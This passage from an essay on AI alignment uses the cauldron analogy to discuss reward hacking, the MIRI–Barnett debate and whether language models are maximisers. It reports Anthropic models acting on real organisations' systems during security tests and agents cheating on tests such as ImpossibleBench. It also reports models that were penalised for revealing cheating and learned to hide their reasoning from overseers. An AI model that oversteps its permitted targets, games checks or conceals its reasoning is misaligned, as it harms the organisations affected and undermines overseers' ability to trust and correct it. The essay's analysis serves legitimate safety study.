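The incidents at Anthropic are harder to classify. In 2026 its models acted on real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it did find "biased reasoning", which it says has decreased across its models over time. If the bias favours conclusions that let the task continue, the incidents fall between mistaken belief and excessive effort. The agent is wrong about its situation, but correcting one fact may not help, because it may find another reason to continue. Anthropic had no warning of behaviour this severe from its pre-release checks. It has since added a misconfigured exercise that cannot be solved using only the permitted targets, which applies the idea behind ImpossibleBench to security.

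### Does the example still apply?

Language models have also changed the argument about the cauldron. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's staff should shift towards thinking alignment is easier than they had expected. He distinguishes the problem of writing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of getting an AI to care about the function's judgments. Barnett claims that MIRI used to present both as hard, and cites a straightforward reading of Soares's talk about the cauldron. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to solving the first problem. It will answer sensibly if asked whether flooding the workshop is an acceptable way to fill a cauldron.

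Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had said in another exchange that the cauldron was never an example of a machine with wrong beliefs. He thinks the difficulty is finding a consistent ranking of outcomes that would lead a machine that *maximises* it to finish the job without doing serious damage. He sees no obvious way to make this easier, whether the designer writes the ranking or trains it in. He also conceded that MIRI should have said more about whether training gives a system the goal its designers intended.

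Both have a point. Barnett's evidence matters because a language model can supply much of what Mickey's score leaves out, such as keeping the floor dry. But a better score alone would not stop a maximiser from pouring every bucket it safely could.

Mickey could also score each plan by the language model's verdict, but the verdict would then be another sensor reading. In the debate over Barnett's argument, one commenter imagined a smarter AI that optimises for the language model's approval and ends up with nonsense that happens to earn it. Another doubted that the model's judgement would hold up far from anything in its training. Barnett replied that people don't need a machine to plan a utopia, and that ordinary morality already includes a caution against drastic and irreversible acts. His reply answers the doubt about unfamiliar situations better than the worry about an AI that searches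 for the language model's errors.

Knowing what people want has not been enough to stop AI systems from cheating. Rogero notes that agents sometimes ignore an instruction even while they refer to it in their working notes. *AI Finds A Way (2026)*, a collection of cases from many branches of AI, reaches the same conclusion. The common sense that language models learn from human writing has not stopped them from exploiting objectives in ways that defeat their purpose, but it does seem to make the models easier to instruct. An instruction to stop and report a problem cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the short problems, whereas telling the robot hand of 2017 to stop and report a bad camera angle would have achieved nothing.

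### Are present systems maximisers?

The other objection is to premise 1 of the argument for endless pouring, that the broom ranks plans by their probability of success. A language model is a network that training has adjusted until its outputs score well, and no line in its program computes an expected score for every plan and picks the highest. Bensinger defends talk of utility functions as a useful abstraction, since it is hard to discuss an AI's goals without saying that it prefers some outcomes to others. Yudkowsky's argument from consistency supports this usage only for agents advanced enough to avoid self-defeating behavior.

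GPT-4o mini, with its 10,984 surplus units, was not such an agent. GPT-5 is much more capable, but how strongly it pursued passing tests depended on the wording of the prompt and on whether it had an acceptable way to give up. That would not happen if it had a fixed goal of passing tests. However, agents that try one route after another to the same answer key behave much as they would if they were searching for the highest score, and so does the model that Qi and colleagues trained. Such systems may maximise in some situations and act out of habit in others.

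We would learn more from an experiment on finished tasks. Suppose an agent has repaired a program, its tests have passed, and it may keep checking and correcting its work, with a stated penalty for each check. A maximiser should check more when the penalty is smaller. In the earlier calculation, the broom poured six buckets when the penalty for each was 0.001 and sixteen when it was a millionth. An agent that checks its work because people usually check theirs would stop after two or three checks with either penalty. If agents checked more and more as the penalty fell, and started to look for new kinds of evidence once the old checks could reveal nothing more, premise 1 would describe them well.

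Turner's experiment on tampering gives the agent a choice between the reward without the task and the task without the reward, in surroundings unlike those of its training. The agent must not be able to tell which option the experimenters want, or it might choose the task only to please a grader. Its working notes may help to rule this out, but only if nobody has trained on them. Rogero reports that when developers penalised models for notes that revealed cheating, the models could learn to hide the reasoning and go on cheating.
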